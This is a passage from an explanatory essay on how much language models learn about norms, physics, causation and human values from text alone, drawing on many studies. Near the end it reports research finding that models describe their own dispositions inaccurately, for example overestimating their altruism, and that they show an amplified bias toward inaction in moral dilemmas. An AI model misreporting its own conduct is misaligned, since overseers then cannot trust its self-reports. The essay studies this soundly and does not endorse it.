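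Asking one model is still much cheaper than recruiting six strangers, and GPT-4.5's estimates were good. But all four models accept images, so their scores can't show what a model can learn from text alone. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (2024) provides older but closer evidence, from school-level questions about social norms on which random guessing gives 38%. GPT-3.5, which Xu and colleagues treat as text-only, got 89%, and the text-only chatbot Llama 2 70B got 84%. Both had been through post-training, and school questions are easier than judging how Americans feel about mumbling at the movies. Still, these scores suggest that a model can learn a good deal about norms without images.

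### Ninety societies

A model could do well in the American survey by learning norms that hold almost everywhere, such as that people shouldn't belch in a job interview. To test local knowledge, researchers need to compare societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) did this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using data from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, bargaining or kissing, with one of 10 situations.

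The researchers first asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario. They then preregistered two predictions and confirmed both with three newer models.

Eriksson and colleagues separate the magnitude of differences between societies from their pattern. Suppose three societies rate arguing in a restaurant at −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimated −0.4, 0 and +0.4 would have the pattern right but the differences at 40% of their true size. If it instead estimated +1, −1 and 0, it would have the right magnitude but the wrong pattern, with a correlation of −0.5. The table gives both measures, averaged over the scenarios. It also gives the correlation across the scenarios within each society and the share of people the model beat, both averaged over the societies.

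| Model | Magnitude of differences (1 = correct) | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The models predicted fairly well which behaviours a society accepts more than others, but not which societies accept a given behaviour more than others do. Noise in the survey explains little of the weakness across societies, because a perfect model would have reached a correlation of about 0.90. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the largest share of people at predicting norms but had the lowest correlation across societies, so beating individuals is a poor measure of a model's local knowledge. That share also varied by society, ranging for GPT-5 from 5% of respondents to 94%.

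The low magnitudes may result from the weak pattern. Someone who is unsure which of two countries is stricter can limit their error by giving them similar numbers. A forecaster whose estimates correlate at 0.27 with the truth minimizes squared error when those estimates vary 27% as much as the truth does. The models' estimates already varied more than that, so making them vary as much as the truth would probably make them less accurate.

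The English prompts might have held the models back, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in local languages, with 30 scenarios in 16 societies. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates varied more, though still less than the survey ratings. In a separate test with four societies and their four languages, the extra variation matched the real differences better for two of the models but not for the other two. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the models could reproduce the differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

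When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's were closest to its estimates for Australia. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other nations. It is unclear how much this reflects who writes most of the training text.

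The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. The large share of students doesn't seem to explain the models' poor results. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings, the correlation was 0.30, against 0.28 for the general question. A national average also hides disagreement within a country. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that people agreed less when judging situations from their own country than when judging situations from other countries.

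### Do models learn the norms that people discuss?

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other three models ranked the behaviours similarly.

People who object to kissing or flirting often call it vulgar. The survey asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The models captured differences between societies better for behaviours that respondents more often described as vulgar rather than inconsiderate or lacking sense. This was one of the researchers' two registered predictions, and it held after they allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario.

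Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgar behaviour more openly than other differences, so models have more text about them to learn from. Travel guides warn tourists about kissing in public, but few would mention that reading a newspaper in a restaurant is slightly less acceptable in one country than another. If so, this supports the view that models learn best the norms that people put into words.

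The evidence for it is weak, though. There were only 15 behaviours, and the survey measured what kind of objection people have, not how much anyone writes about it. A model could also estimate attitudes to kissing, but not to newspapers, from general knowledge about how religious a country is, even if nobody there had written about kissing.

A comparison over time gives the suggestion a little more support. Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, and checked the estimated changes against an older survey of 26 of the same societies. Across all 120 shared scenarios, estimates from three of the four models correlated with the measured changes, at 0.23 to 0.46. Ten of those scenarios were about listening to music on headphones, a habit whose spread people had written about. Without them, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates still correlated clearly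 with the measured changes, at 0.35.

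## How much physics and causation models learn from text

The models in the surveys of everyday norms all accept images, but several text-only models have taken hard physics exams and done well on the kind of problem students solve. The evidence about everyday objects and causes is thinner, and much of it comes from models that developers have since replaced.

### Olympiad problems

*P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 40 models on 13 exams from physics olympiads, contests for the strongest secondary-school students. Each model attempted every problem eight times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, graded the solutions and gave partial credit for correct steps. On average, models could earn up to 52.9 points per exam, and a human contestant needed 29.3 for a gold medal.

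The table shows five text-only models. Its last column comes from a separate test, whose olympiad-level questions have no images.

| Model | Average exam score | Exams at gold level (of 13) | Physics questions without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.0 | 1 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7 | 8 | – |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 33.5 | 10 | 57.3% |
| P1-235B | 35.9 | 12 | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 36.9 | 11 | 67.3% |

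Four of the five averaged above the gold threshold, though the best human contestants averaged 42.2. A gold-level score can be well below the top score. At the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20.2, just above the threshold of 19.7. *HiPhO* (2025), the paper that introduced this collection of exams, reports that 21 of the 37 human gold medallists there beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 22.7.

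Text-only models lose some points because they can't see the diagrams. DeepSeek-V3.2, which takes and produces only text (Artificial Analysis, 2026), did worst on the 2025 European exam, where it got 6.7 of 29 points and gold required 16.5. That exam included optics problems that depended on figures, so the low score may be a poor measure of the model's knowledge of optics. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 8 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the comparison.

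### What pretraining contributed

All five models had been through post-training, so their scores don't show what they learned from pretraining alone. Comparing related models gives some indication of how much post-training added. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model but gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and R1's average exam score is 7.7 points higher. P1, a version of Qwen3 with extra training on physics problems, scores 2.4 points higher than Qwen3 on the exams and 8.5 points higher on the questions without images. Post-training probably added more than these gaps, because V3 and Qwen3 had already had a good deal of it.

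Pretraining must still have supplied much of the physics, because this kind of reinforcement learning can only reward correct solutions that a model already finds sometimes. When Luo and colleagues prepared problems for P1-VL, a related model that accepts images, they had a smaller model try each one 72 times and removed those it solved more than 70% of the time. If it never solved a problem, they had a stronger model check and repair the question, and they discarded the questions it couldn't repair. Their collection began with only 8,033 problems, which is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens of text in pretraining.

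*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) trained models on a similar scale, using about 6,400 questions with answers from a simulator, then tested them on olympiad mechanics problems in words. In one of the models, longer answers went with higher accuracy over the course of training. This fits the idea that post-training mostly taught the model to reason for longer with physics it already knew. But the simulator's answers were also new information, which may explain part of any improvement.

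### Research problems

Olympiad problems resemble thousands of published ones, and newer models may have trained on the solutions to these exams. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced a test that is much harder to pass from memory. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 unpublished challenges, drawing on their own research. Each challenge is meant to resemble a small research project.

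Text-only models improved quickly on this test. In April 2026, the three leading downloadable models, including the text-only DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored between 4% and 12%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 27%. In June, the text-only GLM-5.2 reached 21%, 16 points above GLM-5.1, a model of the same size, according to a later post by Artificial Analysis. By late November, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* was 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

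Claude Fable 5.2 accepts images, but it differs from GLM-5.2 in so many other ways that we can't use the gap between their scores to measure how much images help. GLM-5.2's improvement over the previous version is better evidence. The text-only model's score rose from about 5% to 21%, so the lower score was not the limit of what a model can learn without images.

The 21% score on CritPt is hardly comparable to GPT-4.5's success at predicting American manners, because few physicists could work out CritPt's answers quickly, while most American adults could give the opinions needed for the manners survey. A physics question as easy as those in the survey would be closer to "Which is heavier, a boot or a sock?"

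### Sizes, prices and maps

Researchers began using probes to study such questions through models' internal activity. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity, such as an object's weight, from the numbers inside the model. In 2020, Xikun Zhang and colleagues probed BERT and similar models for the mass, length and price of objects. They found that the models had captured a significant amount of this information, but too little for general common-sense reasoning.

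Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found something like maps and timelines in the text-only Llama 2 models. Their probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines, from the models' internal activity. Few texts list coordinates, but many mention that one town is an hour north of another or that two cities share a river, and enough of these remarks together can show roughly where places are.

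That is good evidence that models can learn from text how things are arranged in the world. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn intuitive physics, because the locations of cities are fixed, while intuitive physics involves predicting how objects move, such as a boot falling over when stood on its toe. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in a model, not that the model uses it to answer questions.

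### Are failures with everyday objects fundamental?

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey many studies and conclude that text-only models fail at everyday physics in a "fundamental" way. They call failures fundamental when they are intrinsic to how developers build and train the models and appear across many tasks. Their examples include mistakes about the size, weight and softness of objects, where objects are relative to each other, gravity and force, and what one can do with an object. People learn these things by seeing and handling objects, which text-only models never do.

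The evidence that these failures are fundamental is weak. The studies of everyday physics in text that Song and colleagues cite in their survey date from 2021 to 2024, so they can't show that models from 2026 still make the same mistakes. The survey also recommends training models on text that spells out the properties of objects and the laws they follow. If that works, the failures are due to what the text left out, and better text could correct them, though perhaps only in the cases that somebody thought to write down.

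The survey also reports that models give inconsistent moral judgements when someone rewords a question, and that people develop moral reasoning through experience while models learn from text. Yet it classifies these failures as limitations in a particular area, not as fundamental ones. This classification doesn't show that text teaches norms better than physics, because the survey doesn't measure the two on a common scale and gives much the same explanation for failures in both.

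Results from newer models are mixed. In the word ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected, the larger of two text-only Qwen3 models did far better on the senses than the smaller one, so the smaller model's weakness there is not intrinsic to learning from text. The larger model did no better on movement, though, which is closer to what a model needs to predict a fall.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tests intuitive physics more directly, with nine sets of questions about how ordinary objects behave under gravity, contact, heat, light and the flow of liquids. One question is whether an object floats or sinks. Every prompt in the seven new sets included two solved examples, because the models' accuracy was too low without them. Two examples can't teach a model which materials float, so part of the difficulty was probably the unfamiliar format.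 The examples may also have shown the models which property mattered, in which case the models already knew something about floating but didn't apply it without that hint.

Text-only models also have trouble when they get plenty of physical detail. A simulator can record the position and speed of every object at every moment as a list of numbers that a model can read. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) reports that language models interpret such lists poorly, but reason better when a program first converts the numbers into labelled events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. Memery and Subr tested this on two collections of physics puzzles and a simulation of pool.

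This suggests that models know something about what happens after a bounce but have trouble recognising one in a column of coordinates. Ordinary writing would produce this pattern, since people write "the ball bounced off the wall" and almost never give its position every hundredth of a second. The result also suggests that missing detail may not be the only reason models fail at intuitive physics, because these prompts included the coordinates and the models still needed the bounce described in words.

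So the evidence doesn't justify the word "fundamental". Nor does it justify concluding that current text-only models predict falling boots as well as people do. Testing that would require giving the newest models unpublished questions about ordinary objects, then comparing their answers with people's answers and with what the objects actually did.

### Repeating a cause and inferring one

A model that has read "shoes carry dirt indoors" can repeat this when someone asks why a floor is dirty. Working out a cause that nobody has written down takes a different ability.

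Suppose a town has 100 tidy households, 80 of which ban shoes indoors, and 100 untidy ones, 20 of which do. Suppose also that the ban has no effect on floors, and that 90% of tidy households and 30% of untidy ones have clean floors with or without it. Then 78% of the homes that ban shoes have clean floors (72 tidy homes and 6 untidy ones out of 100), compared with 42% of the other homes, so the ban looks very effective.

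To find the effect of the ban, one has to ask what would happen if every household adopted it. The calculation takes the share of clean floors among tidy and untidy households separately, then weights each by how common that kind of household is:

P(clean | do(ban)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone imposes the ban instead of observing who has one. The result without the ban is also 0.6, so imposing it has no effect. A text-only model could answer correctly by doing this calculation, or incorrectly by repeating that shoes carry dirt indoors.

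In an older study, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of named variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. The model was right about 97% of the time. But people have written about most such pairs, so it may have recalled the answers rather than inferred them from data.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed this shortcut in Corr2Cause, a 2023 test with more than 200,000 questions. Each question replaces the names with letters, states which variables are correlated, and asks whether a causal claim must follow. For example, A and B might each be correlated with C but not with each other. If no other variables are involved, A and B must both be causes of C. This is easy to accept if A is rain, B is owning a dog and C is mud on the floor. With only letters, a model has to rule out the other arrangements. If C caused both A and B, for instance, A and B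 would normally be correlated.

The 17 models in that study did little better than guessing. Further training on similar questions raised their scores, but the models failed again when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording. They predate models trained to reason at length, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. The rules for such questions fit in a short textbook chapter, and a program can check the answers, much as in formal physics. A current model might therefore do far better on Corr2Cause and still be bad at noticing that a floor is clean because the household is tidy, not because it bans shoes.

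Text also contains the results of interventions, in medical trials, engineering reports and complaints about recipes. A text-only model can learn from these without doing any experiments itself. But it can't choose the next experiment during pretraining, so it depends on people having tried the relevant change and written down what happened.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

Predicting what comes next does not always require knowing the cause. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicts undisturbed orbits very well. Newton's law of gravitation explains why the paths have this shape, and also predicts how they would change if the sun were twice as heavy.

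Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which kind of knowledge a model gets from predicting orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of coordinates. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. The model's predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

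The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so the force didn't depend on the distance between the bodies. When they instead predicted the forces with a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

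The model's failure may reflect the data it was given. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the paths contain almost no information about one of the quantities in the force law. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search again found a nonsensical formula, in which the force shrinks exponentially with distance and depends on only one mass.

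They also ran a more general version of the test that didn't depend on any particular formula. They trained copies of the model on 100 small sets of examples, each with a different simple quantity that depended on the masses, positions and velocities. If the model had organised its knowledge around these properties, it should have given similar answers for planets with similar properties. It often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

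Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. A transformer trained on game records chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained one of their models to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move had taught the model the differences between boards that affected legal moves, and learning the other differences would have helped its predictions less.

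### Three changes that recovered Newtonian forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and made three changes to the training.

The first change was to how the model receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and made every interval a separate token. The model starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, much as a language model has to learn that "boot" and "shoe" are related.

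It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model, the best linear formula explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points in the model's internal map. Since gravity depends on distance, a model with such a poor map can hardly calculate the force. Using fewer intervals helped. In a simpler experiment with waves, the model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of intervals doubled. Liu and colleagues eliminated the problem by giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

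That created a new problem, which the second change addressed. To predict a whole orbit, a model has to use each predicted position as input for the next prediction. Tokens limit the resulting errors because every prediction has to land on one of the fixed intervals. With ordinary numbers, small errors built up until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added small random errors to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the model that used ordinary numbers beat the one that used tokens, however much data they trained on.

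After these two changes, the model still did not calculate forces precisely. When it was given the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (probes explained 99.8% of the variation) but the force less well (about 90%). It predicted the orbit much as Kepler did, by fitting a curve to past positions and extending it.

The third change was to let the model see only the last two positions. In Newtonian mechanics, these are nearly enough to work out the next one. If r is the position, a the acceleration and Δt the short time between observations, then

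r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt².

The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. Probes now explained about 99.9% of the variation in the force, and the shape of the ellipse was harder to recover.

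Suppose an asteroid hits a planet and changes its course. A model that fits one ellipse to the planet's last 100 positions would make wrong predictions as long as some of those positions came from the old orbit. A Newtonian model, which calculates the force, could be right again after two new positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

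Liu and colleagues' result also doesn't fully show that the model discovered gravity. In the simulations they used for this, the sun always had the same mass, so the model could work out the acceleration from the planet's position alone. Vafa and colleagues had varied the sun's mass, which can't be determined from two positions, so restricting the model to two positions would not be enough to solve the original problem. Liu and colleagues also found the forces with probes, which can detect information that a model doesn't use, and they did not show that their model passes the earlier test of learning new tasks from a few examples.

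The Kepler-like model predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, which complicates the hope that better prediction leads to deeper understanding. Using 100 positions made the Kepler-like model less sensitive to noise. The researchers got the Newtonian model by withholding information that would have improved its predictions.

### From coordinates to prose

The orbit models were trained on coordinates, with no text, so the experiments are evidence about what models learn from prediction, not about what text contains. A language model doesn't have to discover Newton's law from the positions of planets, because thousands of books state it and work through examples. This is a large advantage in formal physics, and it probably explains why text-only models can win olympiad medals when a transformer trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits could not find the force law.

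The advantage is smaller for matters that nobody has explained in writing. On those, a language model is more like the orbit models, because it gets many examples and only has to predict what comes next. With norms, for example, a model might predict how Americans rate hundreds of behaviours without having learned why they object to any of them, and then predict wrongly when a new situation changes the reason. High accuracy on familiar cases would not show whether the model had learned the reasons, just as accurate orbit predictions did not show whether the orbit models had learned the physics.

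A model that has read the law of gravitation won't necessarily use it. Vafa and colleagues gave 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, along with ten values of an unnamed "outcome", to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them to fill in the missing values. The outcome was the gravitational force. The masses don't change within one system, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance. A model that guessed the outcome was force could have calculated every missing value from a single known one, but most of the predictions were poor.

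The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are from 2025 and accept images. They could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt didn't mention force, and they mostly failed to recognise that the law applied. Similarly, a model planning how to keep a carpet clean may not think of a guest's embarrassment until somebody asks.

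## Whether writing records what people value and do

Textbooks state the law of gravitation because students don't know it yet, but most writing leaves out what readers already know or expect, such as that ripe bananas are yellow or that a friend returned an umbrella as promised. This creates a gap, called reporting bias, between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Reporting bias limits what a text-only model can learn about both objects and people, though probably not equally.

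### Late guests and crashed planes

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. Some of the mentions must refer to other years and countries, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

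Counting alone can't correct for this. Let P be how often an event happens and r the chance that someone writes about it when it does. Then

mentions of A / mentions of B = (P(A)/P(B)) × (r(A)/r(B)).

The web text mentions about 15 late arrivals for each punctual one. If people are on time nine times out of ten, a late arrival is about 140 times as likely to be written about as a punctual one. If they are on time only half the time, it is about 15 times as likely. The counts fit both possibilities, so a learner needs other evidence, such as a railway's punctuality figures, to tell how often people are on time.

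Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias mainly to two habits: people leave out what they expect listeners to know, and they prefer to talk about what interests them. People almost never write down knowledge so basic that they had it before they could speak, such as the fact that solid objects keep their shape or that nobody can grab something out of reach. Gordon and Van Durme also list the fact that people do things for reasons, such as getting food or avoiding suffering, so the bias affects knowledge of people too.

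Writers do indirectly reveal some of what they leave unsaid. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A guest who apologises for being late reveals that guests are supposed to be on time.

### Can a larger model see past the green bananas?

"Green banana" is much more common in Google's collection of digitised books than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found more generally that people are less likely to mention an object's colour if it has only one typical colour. RoBERTa, a small language model, ranked green first when researchers asked it for the colour of most bananas.

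In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested larger text-only models on the colours of objects. They used 521 objects and 11 colours, and took people's judgements as the standard. Choosing the colour that most often came before an object's name in the books was right for 36% of objects, and small models did about as well. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 63% and PaLM 65%. On the 198 objects with one typical colour, where reporting bias should be strongest, the book counts got 44% right, GPT-3 82% and PaLM 81%.

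As the models grew, their answers became more like people's but stopped getting closer to the book counts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may have found the typical colours in longer passages, or learned that writers use "most" for ordinary cases. Either way, the models would still have learned from text something that people seldom say outright. But colour is an easy case, since the answer is a single word that somebody has probably written down.

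Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found a version of the problem in image captions that is harder to fix. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection from the web, describe where one thing is in relation to another. Someone who captions a photo of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will then fall. CLIP models, which learn to match images with such captions, scored close to chance on questions about position and about before and after. Larger models and more training data barely helped with either.

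The researchers also had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions included anything about what came before or after the scene, compared with 44% when people were told to include it. People could therefore supply this information but saw no reason to unless asked. Captions written by GPT-4 had similar gaps, so developers can't count on a model's own writing to supply what people leave out.

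The two studies reach different conclusions about scale partly because they tested different knowledge. Kamath and colleagues point out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". CLIP also learns from captions, which are much shorter than novels or repair manuals, whose writers often say what happened next. The results for CLIP are therefore weak evidence of how much a large text-only model can learn.

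### Which side it harms more

Reporting bias probably distorts written evidence about formal physics the least, but it distorts evidence about intuitive physics a good deal. Among values, it least distorts evidence about norms. A complaint about a late guest is good evidence that people disapprove of lateness, even though it is poor evidence of how often guests are late. A model that judged how common lateness is by how often it is mentioned on the web would greatly overestimate it, but would still be right about what people think of it.

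The bias is more damaging for revealed preferences, which depend on what people usually do. Millions of kept promises leave no written trace. Text records ordinary conduct about as poorly as it records ordinary physical events, such as boots falling.

Writers also reveal something about their values by what they choose to mention. Gordon and Van Durme note that reports of forest fires in California mention the people killed and the homes destroyed, but seldom the chipmunks. The reports therefore undercount dead animals, but they are a fairly good guide to what readers care about. Writers leave out the chipmunks because few people care about them, but they may also leave out things they value because those things are routine. A man who spends every evening quietly at home may never write about it, even if he would miss those evenings more than anything he does write about.

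Larger models don't seem to overcome this problem automatically with social knowledge. Nguyen and Watts (2025) compared models' and people's judgments of which statements are common sense in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. Most models did worse than the median person. When the researchers used models to simulate a population, the simulated people's agreement with each statement correlated only modestly with real people's. Small downloadable models were surprisingly competitive with the leading commercial ones.

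### Bodily drives and ideas that spread

People may also leave out part of what they value because they don't put it into words, even for themselves. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in a comment on Millidge's 2023 essay, which had argued that people take most of their values from the language around them. Kulveit thought that, besides hunger and a need for shelter, evolution had to give people drives towards reproduction, and probably towards social status, that stay active when a person is fed and safe. The body also keeps supplying rewards, which influence what the brain's world model learns.

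In the comment, Kulveit quoted his earlier post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, which warns against relying on the part of the mind that narrates and rationalises. That part may be the one most occupied with social rules and with ideas that pass from person to person. Values learned from it might reflect a society's norms, and whatever helps its ideas spread, more than they reflect the whole person. He added that such ideas can take over a deeper drive. For example, someone who feels compassion may adopt a theory of how to help people and then spend her time recruiting others to the theory.

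If Kulveit is right, writing about values has its own reporting bias. A resident might write ten posts supporting shoe-free homes because her neighbours applaud them, and none about how much she likes wearing warm boots indoors. A model trained on her posts would learn which opinion spreads well in her town.

Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding and that such drives affect which values spread. But people act on nearly all of these drives through concepts they get from language. Someone who wants status tries to live up to whatever the people around her admire, which may be piety in one town and wealth in another, and a model can learn from text what each town admires. Millidge also accepted that ideas take over deeper drives in people, but thought this wasn't necessarily bad, because a person can only care about an outside goal if some inner motive supports it.

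This reply works for what people seek, but not for how strongly they seek it. Novels are full of ambition and envy, so a text-only model can learn that these exist. It is much harder to learn from a novel how much comfort a typical person would give up for a little more status. Kulveit's earlier post also has a point in favour of text. If much of what a person wants is for their wants to fit with other people's, a group's values may be easier to learn by observing all its members than by studying one of them alone, and an online forum records a group.

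Millidge hoped that a machine without human appetites could follow what people say rather than what they do. This raises the question of whether people really want to live by the values they profess. Millidge said that many people, when asked, want their instincts and habits to influence them less, but Kulveit guessed that many would enjoy being more spontaneous. Millidge was unsure whether people would still endorse their professed values after reflection, and thought that methods based on those values would suit near-term systems but not ones that rapidly improve themselves.

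### What people say and what they choose

Economists have long studied hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), most economists until recently saw this bias as a reason not to use people's answers about imagined choices at all.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites an estimate, pooled from many studies, that people's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47, which means intentions explain about 22% of the variation in behaviour. This estimate is for intentions about a specific act at a specific time, and broad personality traits predict behaviour less well. A model that could predict exactly what people say they intend to do, with no other information about them, would still be wrong about a lot of what they do.

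Text contains some accounts of what people do. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that people usually answer straightforwardly when asked what they did, but often don't do what they say they will. Few records follow one person for a long time, which makes it harder to learn how intentions turn out. The paper also reports that personality traits correlated more strongly in interviews with simulated people than they do in real people, which suggests that the simulated people were too consistent.

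The best test would have a model predict both what a group of people say they would choose and what the same people then choose. Most studies of stated and revealed preferences in language models instead test whether a model's description of itself matches its own behaviour.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model a 300-item questionnaire 30 times. The items covered habits that language models have, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. Contreras then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between self-description and rated behaviour was 0.09. Only wordiness had a clearly higher correlation, at 0.40.

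Other studies found similar gaps. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 75% of models overestimated their own altruism. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, the more strongly a model agreed with a statement, the less its corresponding behaviour generally showed the trait. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that stated intentions substantially predicted behaviour when the model could still see its earlier answers, though the model may just have been staying consistent with them.

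*Alignment Revisited* (2025) expected models to show such a gap because their training text is full of human inconsistencies. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that a model has little basis for describing itself. Text written before a model existed could not show how many disclaimers that model would add. These studies therefore give good reason to distrust what models say about themselves, but they provide little evidence about whether models have learned how people's actions differ from their words.

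Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They studied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Someone with this bias might refuse a coin toss that pays $110 for heads and costs $100 for tails. The researchers gave models detailed scientific reports about the bias, and the models showed more loss aversion when the reports described a stronger bias. The models displayed loss aversion even when the text explicitly called it a bias.

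People often write about bad conduct to criticise it, but a model may copy the conduct anyway. This is a problem for the idea that a machine could follow what people say and not what they do. However, the experiment supplied the reports in the prompt, so it doesn't show that a model learns from criticism in the same way during pretraining.

### Amplified biases in moral decisions

If models learned mostly from what people profess, they might give more high-minded answers than people do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants in the dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group.

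The other dilemmas set the benefits of an action against a moral rule. In these, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results. Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in a second, preregistered study with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not. Suppose an employee discovers that a colleague is stealing. A model with this tendency might answer "no" both when asked whether she should report him and when asked whether she should keep quiet.

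The extra altruism isn't clear evidence that models learned what people say better than what they do. The participants, like the models, only said what they would do, so the study compares two sets of statements. All the models were also chatbots, and post-training may have taught them to sound generous and cautious.

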